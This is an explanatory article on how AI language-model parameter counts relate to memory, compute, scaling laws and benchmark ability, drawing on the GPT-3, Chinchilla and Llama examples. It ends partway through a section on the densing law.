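# Parameter counts as a proxy for AI model capability

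## What is a parameter, and what does a parameter count measure?

A parameter, also called a weight, is an adjustable value inside an AI language model that is set during training, and the parameter count is the number of these values. A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Large models have billions of parameters or more. For some years, more capable models also had more parameters, so people who write about AI came to use the count as shorthand for capability. Developers also put the count in product names. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters.

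*LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?* (Heaven, 2026) explains parameters using the algebraic expression 2a + b, which gives a result once a and b have values. A language model is a similar expression with billions of letters, which are its parameters. The user's text goes in as additional numbers, and a prediction comes out. The input changes with every use, while the parameters keep the values set in training.

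The expression is a neural network, which passes numbers through successive layers of simple connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection. Most leading models now use a network design called the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

### From text to a prediction

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is a good example because the company published the model's dimensions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text as it passes through the layers.

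Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row of 12,288 parameters in a table called the embedding matrix. The model looks up the row for each token in the text and adds a second row that encodes the token's position. The resulting lists of numbers then go through the 96 layers in turn.

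Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The attention block computes three new lists from each token's list, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then blends their values, giving more weight to closer matches. In "the capital of France is", information about "France" can reach the position of "is" this way, and the model predicts the next word from that position. The feed-forward block expands each list to four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 12,288 numbers. After the last layer, GPT-3 uses the embedding matrix again to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. To write a sentence, software picks a token according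 to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Before training, the parameters hold random values and the model's predictions are useless. Training improves them by reducing the loss, which is the average penalty for mispredicting the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard loss, cross-entropy, in which the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. The training algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this process on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

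That long first stage is pretraining. A pretrained model is good at continuing a text but, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), does not yet follow instructions or behave as an assistant would. Post-training covers everything done to the model afterwards, such as further training on example answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. It changes the values of the parameters but normally not their number. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in both pretrained and post-trained versions. Both have 405 billion parameters, but only the post-trained one is much use as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

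### Counting a dense model

GPT-3 and Llama 3 are dense models, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token, apart from embedding look-ups. Nearly all the parameters of a dense transformer sit in a few large matrices, so anyone who knows its dimensions can estimate the total. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) sets out the sum for one layer. Attention needs three matrices to produce the queries, keys and values and a fourth to combine the results, and each has width × width entries. That makes 4 × width². The feed-forward block has one matrix to expand the list fourfold and another to shrink it, which together hold 8 × width². With N for the number of parameters, the whole model comes to

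N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion parameters. The published figure is 175.0 billion. The embedding matrix adds 0.6 billion to the formula's total, and small terms that the formula ignores add slightly more. Under the formula, doubling the number of layers doubles the parameter count, and doubling the width quadruples it.

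The blog post *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters* repeats the count by hand for all eight sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained and comes within about 1% of the published figure for seven of them. The exception is the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the published table is probably wrong. It lists 24 attention heads (parallel sub-units of the attention block) of 128 numbers each, or 3,072 in total, but the model's width is 2,048. The post also finds that in the full-size GPT-3, the feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters, attention about one third, and the embeddings under 1%.

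Embeddings make up a much larger share of the parameters in small models. The smallest GPT-3 has 12 layers and a width of 768, for which the formula gives 85 million parameters; the embedding tables add another 40 million, for the published total of 125 million. Whether to count embeddings is a matter of convention, and the two best-known studies of model scale chose differently. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, because the loss of models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single trend. DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. A table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that Kaplan's convention reduces the count of a 5.2-million-parameter model by 94%, to about 0.3 million, but that of a 902-million-parameter model by only 8%, and the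 difference is negligible for the largest well-known models.

Mixture-of-experts models need two counts because each layer holds several alternative blocks, only a few of which process any one token. The total parameters are all those a computer must store to run the model, and the active parameters are those used for a single token.

### What the count fixes directly

A computer has to hold every parameter in memory, so the count multiplied by the bytes per parameter gives the space the model takes up. At 16 bits, a common format for running models, each parameter takes two bytes, and GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits halves that to 175 gigabytes, and rounding to 4 bits brings it to about 88. EleutherAI's 2023 guide *Transformer Math* adds up to 20% for overhead and reports that 8-bit rounding reduces performance only slightly. An 80-gigabyte processor, a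 common size at the time, could not hold GPT-3 even at 4 bits, and at 16 bits the model would need at least five of them.

Training takes much more memory, because the algorithm stores several other numbers for each parameter, including the direction of its latest change and running averages of earlier changes. EleutherAI's figures for a typical setup total 16 bytes per parameter, which for GPT-3 would be 2.8 terabytes, not counting working space. *TwIST* (2025), a paper on training parts of a transformer separately, gives a rule of thumb of four times the model's size. The two figures agree if that size is measured at 32 bits, or four bytes, per parameter.

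The parameter count also determines most of the computation a dense model does for each token. When a list of numbers passes through a matrix, each entry of the matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition. A dense model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations per token, or some 350 billion for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues add a term for the comparisons between tokens inside the attention blocks, which use no parameters and grow with the length of the text. By their formula, the extra computation, as a share of 2N, is the number of tokens in the text divided by 12 times the width. For GPT-3 at its maximum of 2,048 tokens, that is 1.4%. For a model of the same width working on 128,000 tokens, the limit for Llama 3, it would be 87%, so 2N is a good approximation only for short texts.

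In training, each token costs about three times as much. The model first makes its prediction, at 2N operations. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or 4N. Together that is 6N per token. If D is the number of tokens in the training run, the training compute C, the total number of operations, is

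C ≈ 6ND

Researchers state C in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.79 × 10²⁵; Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. N and D are therefore enough to reproduce the totals that researchers use, but the close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because published totals are often calculated the same way.

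N also leaves out how much data and compute went into training a model. The larger Llama has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it trained on 52 times as many tokens, so it took about 120 times the training compute.

### Why the count became the headline figure

People outside the developer can do this arithmetic only if they know N. Anyone can find N for an open-weight model, such as Llama 3. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters are publicly downloadable and which users can freely modify. It notes that developers who call a release "open" often withhold other components, such as the training data. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through a website or a programming interface, so they rely on the developer to disclose its size.

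Around 2020, developers freely disclosed parameter counts, even for GPT-3, a closed model. OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, a roughly 1,500-fold increase that took two years, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in their abstract by its size, "10x more than any previous non-sparse language model". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also opened its account of GPT-3 with the parameter count and the observation that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, was over 100 times smaller.

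There were good reasons to lead with that number. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, so a better architecture could not explain much of its ability. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 mostly could not. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop held after the release, reports that participants found it remarkable that such capabilities came merely from scaling up the model and its training data. Brown and colleagues had also compared eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that average accuracy across 42 benchmarks (standard tests) rose with size.

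All eight models in that comparison were trained on 300 billion tokens. With D fixed, C = 6ND makes training compute proportional to N, so ranking the models by size also ranked them by compute, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Parameter count was a fair label for these models because they shared a design and a quantity of training data.

The parameter counts of many models on the market today are not public. Heaven writes that AI firms no longer share information about how their models are built. Guesses for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 range from one trillion to seven trillion parameters. The research group Epoch AI still records parameters, training data and compute for more than 3,700 models, but some of its figures are very uncertain because developers disclose so little. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, says that entries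 marked "speculative" have a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction.

People still quote parameter counts for both open-weight and closed models, usually to make a point about a model's ability rather than the memory or computation it needs. What can we infer from the count about what a model can do?

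## How much does adding parameters improve a model?

Adding parameters lowers a model's loss, but the size of the improvement depends on how much text the model trains on. Researchers describe this relationship with formulas called scaling laws, which they fit to many small training runs and use to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 used scaling laws to reach conflicting conclusions about how large a model to build, and later work has mostly supported DeepMind's.

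### The 2020 advice: build larger models

At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of a model made little difference. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48 layers and about as many parameters. Size made a steady difference. When models had enough text and trained until they had almost stopped improving, the loss L followed a power law:

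L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameter count N cut the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), and a tenfold increase cut it by 16%. These reductions hold only when there is enough training text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to get the full reduction.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, because C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token than small ones do. They concluded that the best use of a budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off. In their fit, the best size grew as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

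This law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. By early 2022 the largest dense model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but had trained on slightly less text.

### The 2022 advice: more data as well

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, challenged that advice. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways:

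- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. On a chart of loss against size, the results for one budget form a valley. Models on the left are too small, models on the right have seen too little text, and the lowest point marks the best size.
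- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

In these three analyses, the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46. Size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. By the first method, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 205 billion training tokens and a 67-billion-parameter model needs 1.5 trillion, or slightly over 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

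DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test the new law, the team spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model did better on nearly every test:

| Test | Gopher (280B) | Chinchilla (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
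| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The two runs also differed slightly in optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), tokenizer and mix of text, so the balance of size and data may not explain the whole gain. DeepMind had no other pair of runs at this scale. Even so, this pair shows that a model can have four times the parameters of another, take as much compute to train, and perform worse.

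### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters, had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so the results they took partway through came before the rate had finished falling, and looked worse than those of a short run with a schedule matched to its length.

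*Resolving Discrepancies* tested this idea by reproducing the 2020 study and correcting one thing at a time. On one of its two datasets, before any corrections, the best size grew as C^0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting their figure to 0.73. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had ignored, lowered the exponent to 0.71. The warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, had been far too long for small models, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run, as DeepMind had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size gave 0.50, which is DeepMind's result.

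*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap to the 2020 study's omission of embeddings, which make up a large share of the parameters only in small models. As models grow, a count that omits embeddings rises faster than the full count, so the best size seems to grow faster than it does. Applying the 2020 study's counting method and range of sizes to DeepMind's formula gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations overlap because in both, the 2020 study left out a part of the model that matters most at small sizes. Both papers support DeepMind's conclusion.

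### Predicting the loss from size and data

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Adding parameters shrinks only A/N^α. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

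These values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these runs badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla. Most of the poor fit came from rounding, chiefly of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest, along with the ratio of 70, arose because DeepMind's researchers had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting software stop too early. They confirmed this mistake. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and they imply a ratio of around 20.

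The ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the loss for a given budget is lowest when the two penalties are the same size, which happens when D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with both exponents at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

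GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3 8B show how size and data trade off in the formula. GPT-3 has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B (175 billion versus 8 billion), but Llama 3 8B was trained on 50 times as many tokens (15 trillion versus 300 billion).

| Fit | Model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3 | 1.690 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
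| Original | Llama 3 8B | 1.690 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| Corrected | GPT-3 | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Corrected | Llama 3 8B | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

With the original values, the formula predicts a lower loss for the small model, but the corrected values put GPT-3 ahead by only 0.014. Besiroglu and colleagues could read a single loss from the chart only to about that accuracy, so the formula can't reliably show which model is better. Small differences in loss can also correspond to very large differences in the amount of training data. To match GPT-3's predicted loss, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 2.6 trillion tokens under the original fit and about 70 trillion under the corrected one.

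Under the corrected fit, doubling GPT-3's parameters without adding text would lower its predicted loss by 0.013, or 0.6%. Doubling the text instead would lower it by 0.030, or 1.5%. The 5% gain in the 2020 law applied to models that had all the text they could use, and GPT-3 had far less than that.

The losses in the table are predictions, not measurements of the two models. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text and tokenizer, so the table compares two hypothetical models of these sizes trained on DeepMind's data. Losses on different datasets are not strictly comparable, because some text is easier to predict and tokenizers split text differently.

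The form of the equation adds further error. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to two large sets of training runs and found it accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several percent where size and data were most out of balance. GPT-3 has 1.7 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B has about 1,900, so both are badly out of balance, in opposite directions. An error of even 3% would be 0.06, which is more than the gap between the two models under either fit.

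The equation treats the two penalties as independent, but Videau and colleagues found that raising size and data together helps more than the separate gains would suggest. They added one exponent, k, to link them:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On one set of runs, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models that were larger and trained for longer than those used in the fit. On the other set, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

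### Why developers train small models for so long

Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. This ratio does not account for the compute needed to run the model, which is about 2N operations per token. A popular model may process trillions of tokens, in which case a smaller model trained for longer can save more compute in use than the extra training requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models such as Llama 3 8B as deliberately overtrained for this reason. Llama 3 8B took about 2.3 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it uses only about 1/22 as much per token when running.

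In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated the savings by adding the compute used to train a model to the compute used to run it. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained at DeepMind's ratio and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text would give the same loss and use 17% less compute in total.

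The plan works only if small models keep improving with more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that the loss kept falling as far as they tested, which was 10,000 tokens per parameter for a model of 150 million parameters and up to 1,000 for larger ones. But the loss fell more slowly than predicted by scaling laws fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, so the table's loss for Llama 3 8B may be too low.

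Overtraining weakens the link between size and loss. When nearly every large model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a larger model could be expected to have a lower loss. Now the ratio of tokens to parameters varies enormously, even within one family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, under Meta's scaling law, the optimal choice for its largest model was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family on about 46 times as many tokens per parameter. We can still rank models by size if they share a training recipe and a quantity of text, but to compare models from different developers or years, we also need to know the number of training tokens, D.

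A further reason to overtrain is that many systems now produce several answers to a question and keep one, and a small model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared models that had the same training budget and the same compute for answering. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best model trained at a conventional ratio had 455 million parameters and succeeded 27.3% of the time. The small model had about 27 attempts per question and the large one about two, and a single correct attempt counted as success. In practice this advantage depends on being able to recognise the correct answer, and the study tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

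Overtraining can make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same post-training. Before post-training, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. In smaller models, the researchers found that the longer a model has trained, the more a change of a given size to its parameters damages what it has learned, which is probably the cause. They did not see the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Roberts and colleagues found that after post-training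 the best amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller, but still well above DeepMind's ratio.

Overtraining also uses a great deal of text, and good text is limited. Developers can repeat it, but repetition changes the value of extra parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports on hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters, trained on the same text as many as 16 times. Larger models overfit sooner, meaning that they learned the particular text at the expense of predicting new text. Yet past a certain amount of repetition, further passes made models worse, and the compute was better spent on a larger model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that DeepMind's formula fails when text repeats, and that a law linking size and data fits much better. A developer who has run out of new text therefore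 has a reason to add parameters again.

### From loss to ability

Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, but the people who use it care about whether it can do a task. A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a test score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's loss on each token is L, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−10L). As the loss falls in equal steps from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the score rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5% and 37%.

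Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. A model may gradually give more probability to the right answer, but its score on that question doesn't rise until the right answer is more probable than any wrong one. Meta therefore forecast the scores of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps. It predicted how much probability the model would give to correct answers, then converted this to accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to results from earlier models.

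Averages over many tasks are easier to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and found that the average error on 17 tasks followed the loss along a smooth curve. They used small runs to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. They chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because a 154-million-parameter model beat chance on them by at least ten points. This excluded tasks where ability might appear only in larger models. The curve applied only to models trained on the same data, and errors on individual tasks were often hard to predict.

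The difference between Gopher and Chinchilla was also uneven. Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and a higher average score on MMLU. Gopher still scored higher on MMLU's questions in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

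## Why do models of the same size differ so much in ability?

Models with the same parameter count can differ in the text they learned from, their post-training and how long they reason before they answer. All three have changed a great deal since 2023. Meta's Llama models show the effect of these changes most clearly, because Meta released a model of 65 to 70 billion parameters five times in 22 months and published scores for each.

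### Five Llama models of about 70 billion parameters

| Model | Released | Training tokens | MMLU | HumanEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 63.4% | 23.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2.0 trillion | 68.9% | 25.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | over 15 trillion | 79.5% | 81.7% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | about 15 trillion | 86.0% | 80.5% | 68.0% |
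| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | about 15 trillion | 86.0% | 88.4% | 77.0% |

HumanEval tests whether a model can write short computer programs, and MATH consists of school mathematics problems, many of them hard. The first model's code and mathematics scores come from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), and the MMLU scores for the first two models come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The remaining figures come from the pages where Meta published Llama 3 and from *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (Meta, 2024).

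The rows are not perfectly comparable. The MMLU scores are for pretrained models in the first three rows and post-trained models in the last two. The code and mathematics scores are all for post-trained models, except Llama 1's. Meta also changed the format of some tests. But these differences are small compared with the rise in mathematics scores from 11% to 77%, and the first model has only 7% fewer parameters than the last.

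Outside test results agree with Meta's. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 41% and Meta's July 2023 model scored 26%. Each question has four options, so 26% is about what guessing would achieve. Both models are now far behind the best score on Epoch AI's list, which is 97%.

### More and better text

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 40% more text than it used for Llama 1 65B. When Touvron and colleagues tested both models in the same way, Llama 2 scored 5.5 points higher on MMLU and 7.7 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The two main design changes were that Llama 2 could process twice as much text at once and that its attention blocks shared some of their keys and values to save memory. Meta tested each change by training pairs of smaller models on 150 billion tokens, one with the change and one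 without. Most scores on standard tests differed by less than two points, in either direction, so Llama 2's gain probably came from its training text. Meta had also cleaned that text more carefully and given factual sources more weight, so the effect of using more text can't be separated from the effect of using better text.

The next step was much larger, from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. The corrected scaling formula in the previous section predicts that this increase would lower the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.034. Without the extra text, a developer would need about 340 billion parameters to get the same reduction.

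That formula doesn't account for the quality of the text, which also improved. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the architecture hardly differs from that of Llama 1 and 2, and the gains come mainly from better and more varied data and from more training. Meta used Llama 2 to label web pages by whether they met a written standard of quality, then trained small, fast classifiers on those labels to filter the web. Meta also trained Llama 3 on more code. Code from GitHub made up 4.5% of Llama 1's training text, or about 63 billion tokens, while code makes up 17% of Llama 3's, or about 2.6 trillion tokens, which is some 40 times as much. This increase makes the jump in HumanEval scores between Llama 2 and Llama 3 less surprising.

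A small amount of well-chosen training text can have a large effect on a model's test score. In one experiment, Meta added the practice questions for MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the last stage of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 24.0% on held-out GSM8K questions and by 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta kept such practice sets out of this stage for the models it released, but other developers may have included them. The experiment suggests small models would gain the most from them.

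### Post-training

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and were pretrained on about the same amount of text with the same cut-off date, so their difference in ability most likely comes from post-training. Meta's post-training data for the newer model included more than 25 million synthetic (software-generated) examples.

The gains were uneven. Scores rose from 68.0% to 77.0% on MATH, from 80.5% to 88.4% on HumanEval, and from 87.5% to 92.1% on an instruction-following test. The score on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, stayed at 86.0%. Llama 3.3 70B also beat Llama 3.1 405B, which has almost six times as many parameters, on MATH, GPQA Diamond and instruction-following.

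Post-training can also lower a score. By Meta's later measurements, Llama 2 70B scored 69.7% on MMLU before post-training and 52.9% after. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 79.5% to 82.0% with post-training. Some of the apparent progress between the post-trained models therefore comes from better post-training rather than a better underlying model.

Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning for this stage. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without giving it example answers to imitate. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its parameter count did not change, but it learned to write much longer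 answers.

### Reasoning before answering

Longer answers help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps therefore gives it more computation for the problem than answering immediately would, and it can use the results of earlier steps in later ones.

Meta has published two different scores for the same pretrained model, Llama 2 70B, on BIG-Bench Hard. In 2023 Touvron and colleagues reported 51.2%, with three worked examples in the input. In 2024 Meta reported 65.7%, again with three examples, but with the model writing out its reasoning. The change of format probably accounts for most of that 14-point difference, which is nearly twice the gain from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

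Another way to spend computation on an answer is to let the model try many times and take the most common result. Touvron and colleagues did this with Llama 1:

| Test and method | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 2.9% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| MATH, vote of 256 | 6.9% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 11.0% | 17.8% | 35.6% | 50.9% |
| GSM8K, vote of 100 | 18.1% | 29.3% | 53.1% | 69.7% |

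With voting, the 33B model beats a single attempt by the 65B model on both tests, but its 256 attempts take about 128 times as much computation. Models trained to reason at length make better use of the extra tokens because they can detect and correct mistakes as they work.

Training a model to reason can outweigh size, as a comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3-mini shows. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest chat model so far. o3-mini, a reasoning model released a month earlier, was sold as a small model and cost less than a fiftieth as much per input token, though OpenAI has published neither model's size. In OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.5, o3-mini scored higher on AIME 2024 (87.3% to 36.7%), GPQA (79.7% to 71.4%) and repairing real software (61.0% to 38.0%). GPT-4.5 scored far higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (62.5% to 15.0%).

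GPT-4.5 did not reason at length, so o3-mini had an advantage in training and in computation per answer. The comparison therefore does not show that GPT-4.5's extra parameters were wasted. A model with GPT-4.5's size and o3-mini's training might well have beaten both.

### Distillation

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a strong large one, a method called distillation. These outputs may be finished answers or the probabilities the large model gave to each possible next token. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to improve the 8B and 70B models during post-training, but did not publish a separate measurement of the effect.

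As one of its tests, DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, its large reasoning model. It used no reinforcement learning. The Llama model's GPQA Diamond score rose to 65.2%, from the 50.5% that Meta had reported. The gain reflects both the training data and longer reasoning, because the model largely learned from R1 to reason at length.

Small models have gained from all of these methods at once. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, reported in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs on a phone, equals or beats OpenAI's GPT-4o on MATH, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. If so, it is roughly level with Llama 3.3 70B, which scores within a few points of GPT-4o on three of those tests. The "E4B" stands for about four billion "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out large embedding tables, so the model stores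 more than four billion. Tunguz calls this a 450-fold compression, but he assumes that GPT-4o has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never published. Llama 3.3 70B's size is known, and comparing Gemma with it gives a reduction of at most about 17-fold in roughly 16 months. Equal scores on four tests, three of them in mathematics and code, also do not establish equal ability in general use.

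### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models are catching up. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

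The reference models have to come from one consistent recipe, so the researchers trained their own. They chose six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and trained each on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then estimated effective size in three steps:

- They measured each reference model's loss on the correct answers to test questions, including written-out reasoning that GPT-4o had supplied. They fitted a formula like DeepMind's to the results.
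- Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so their scores are of little use. The researchers instead took larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family and fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score.
- For each model they wanted to rate, they ran the calculation backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of parameters, assuming that the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens.

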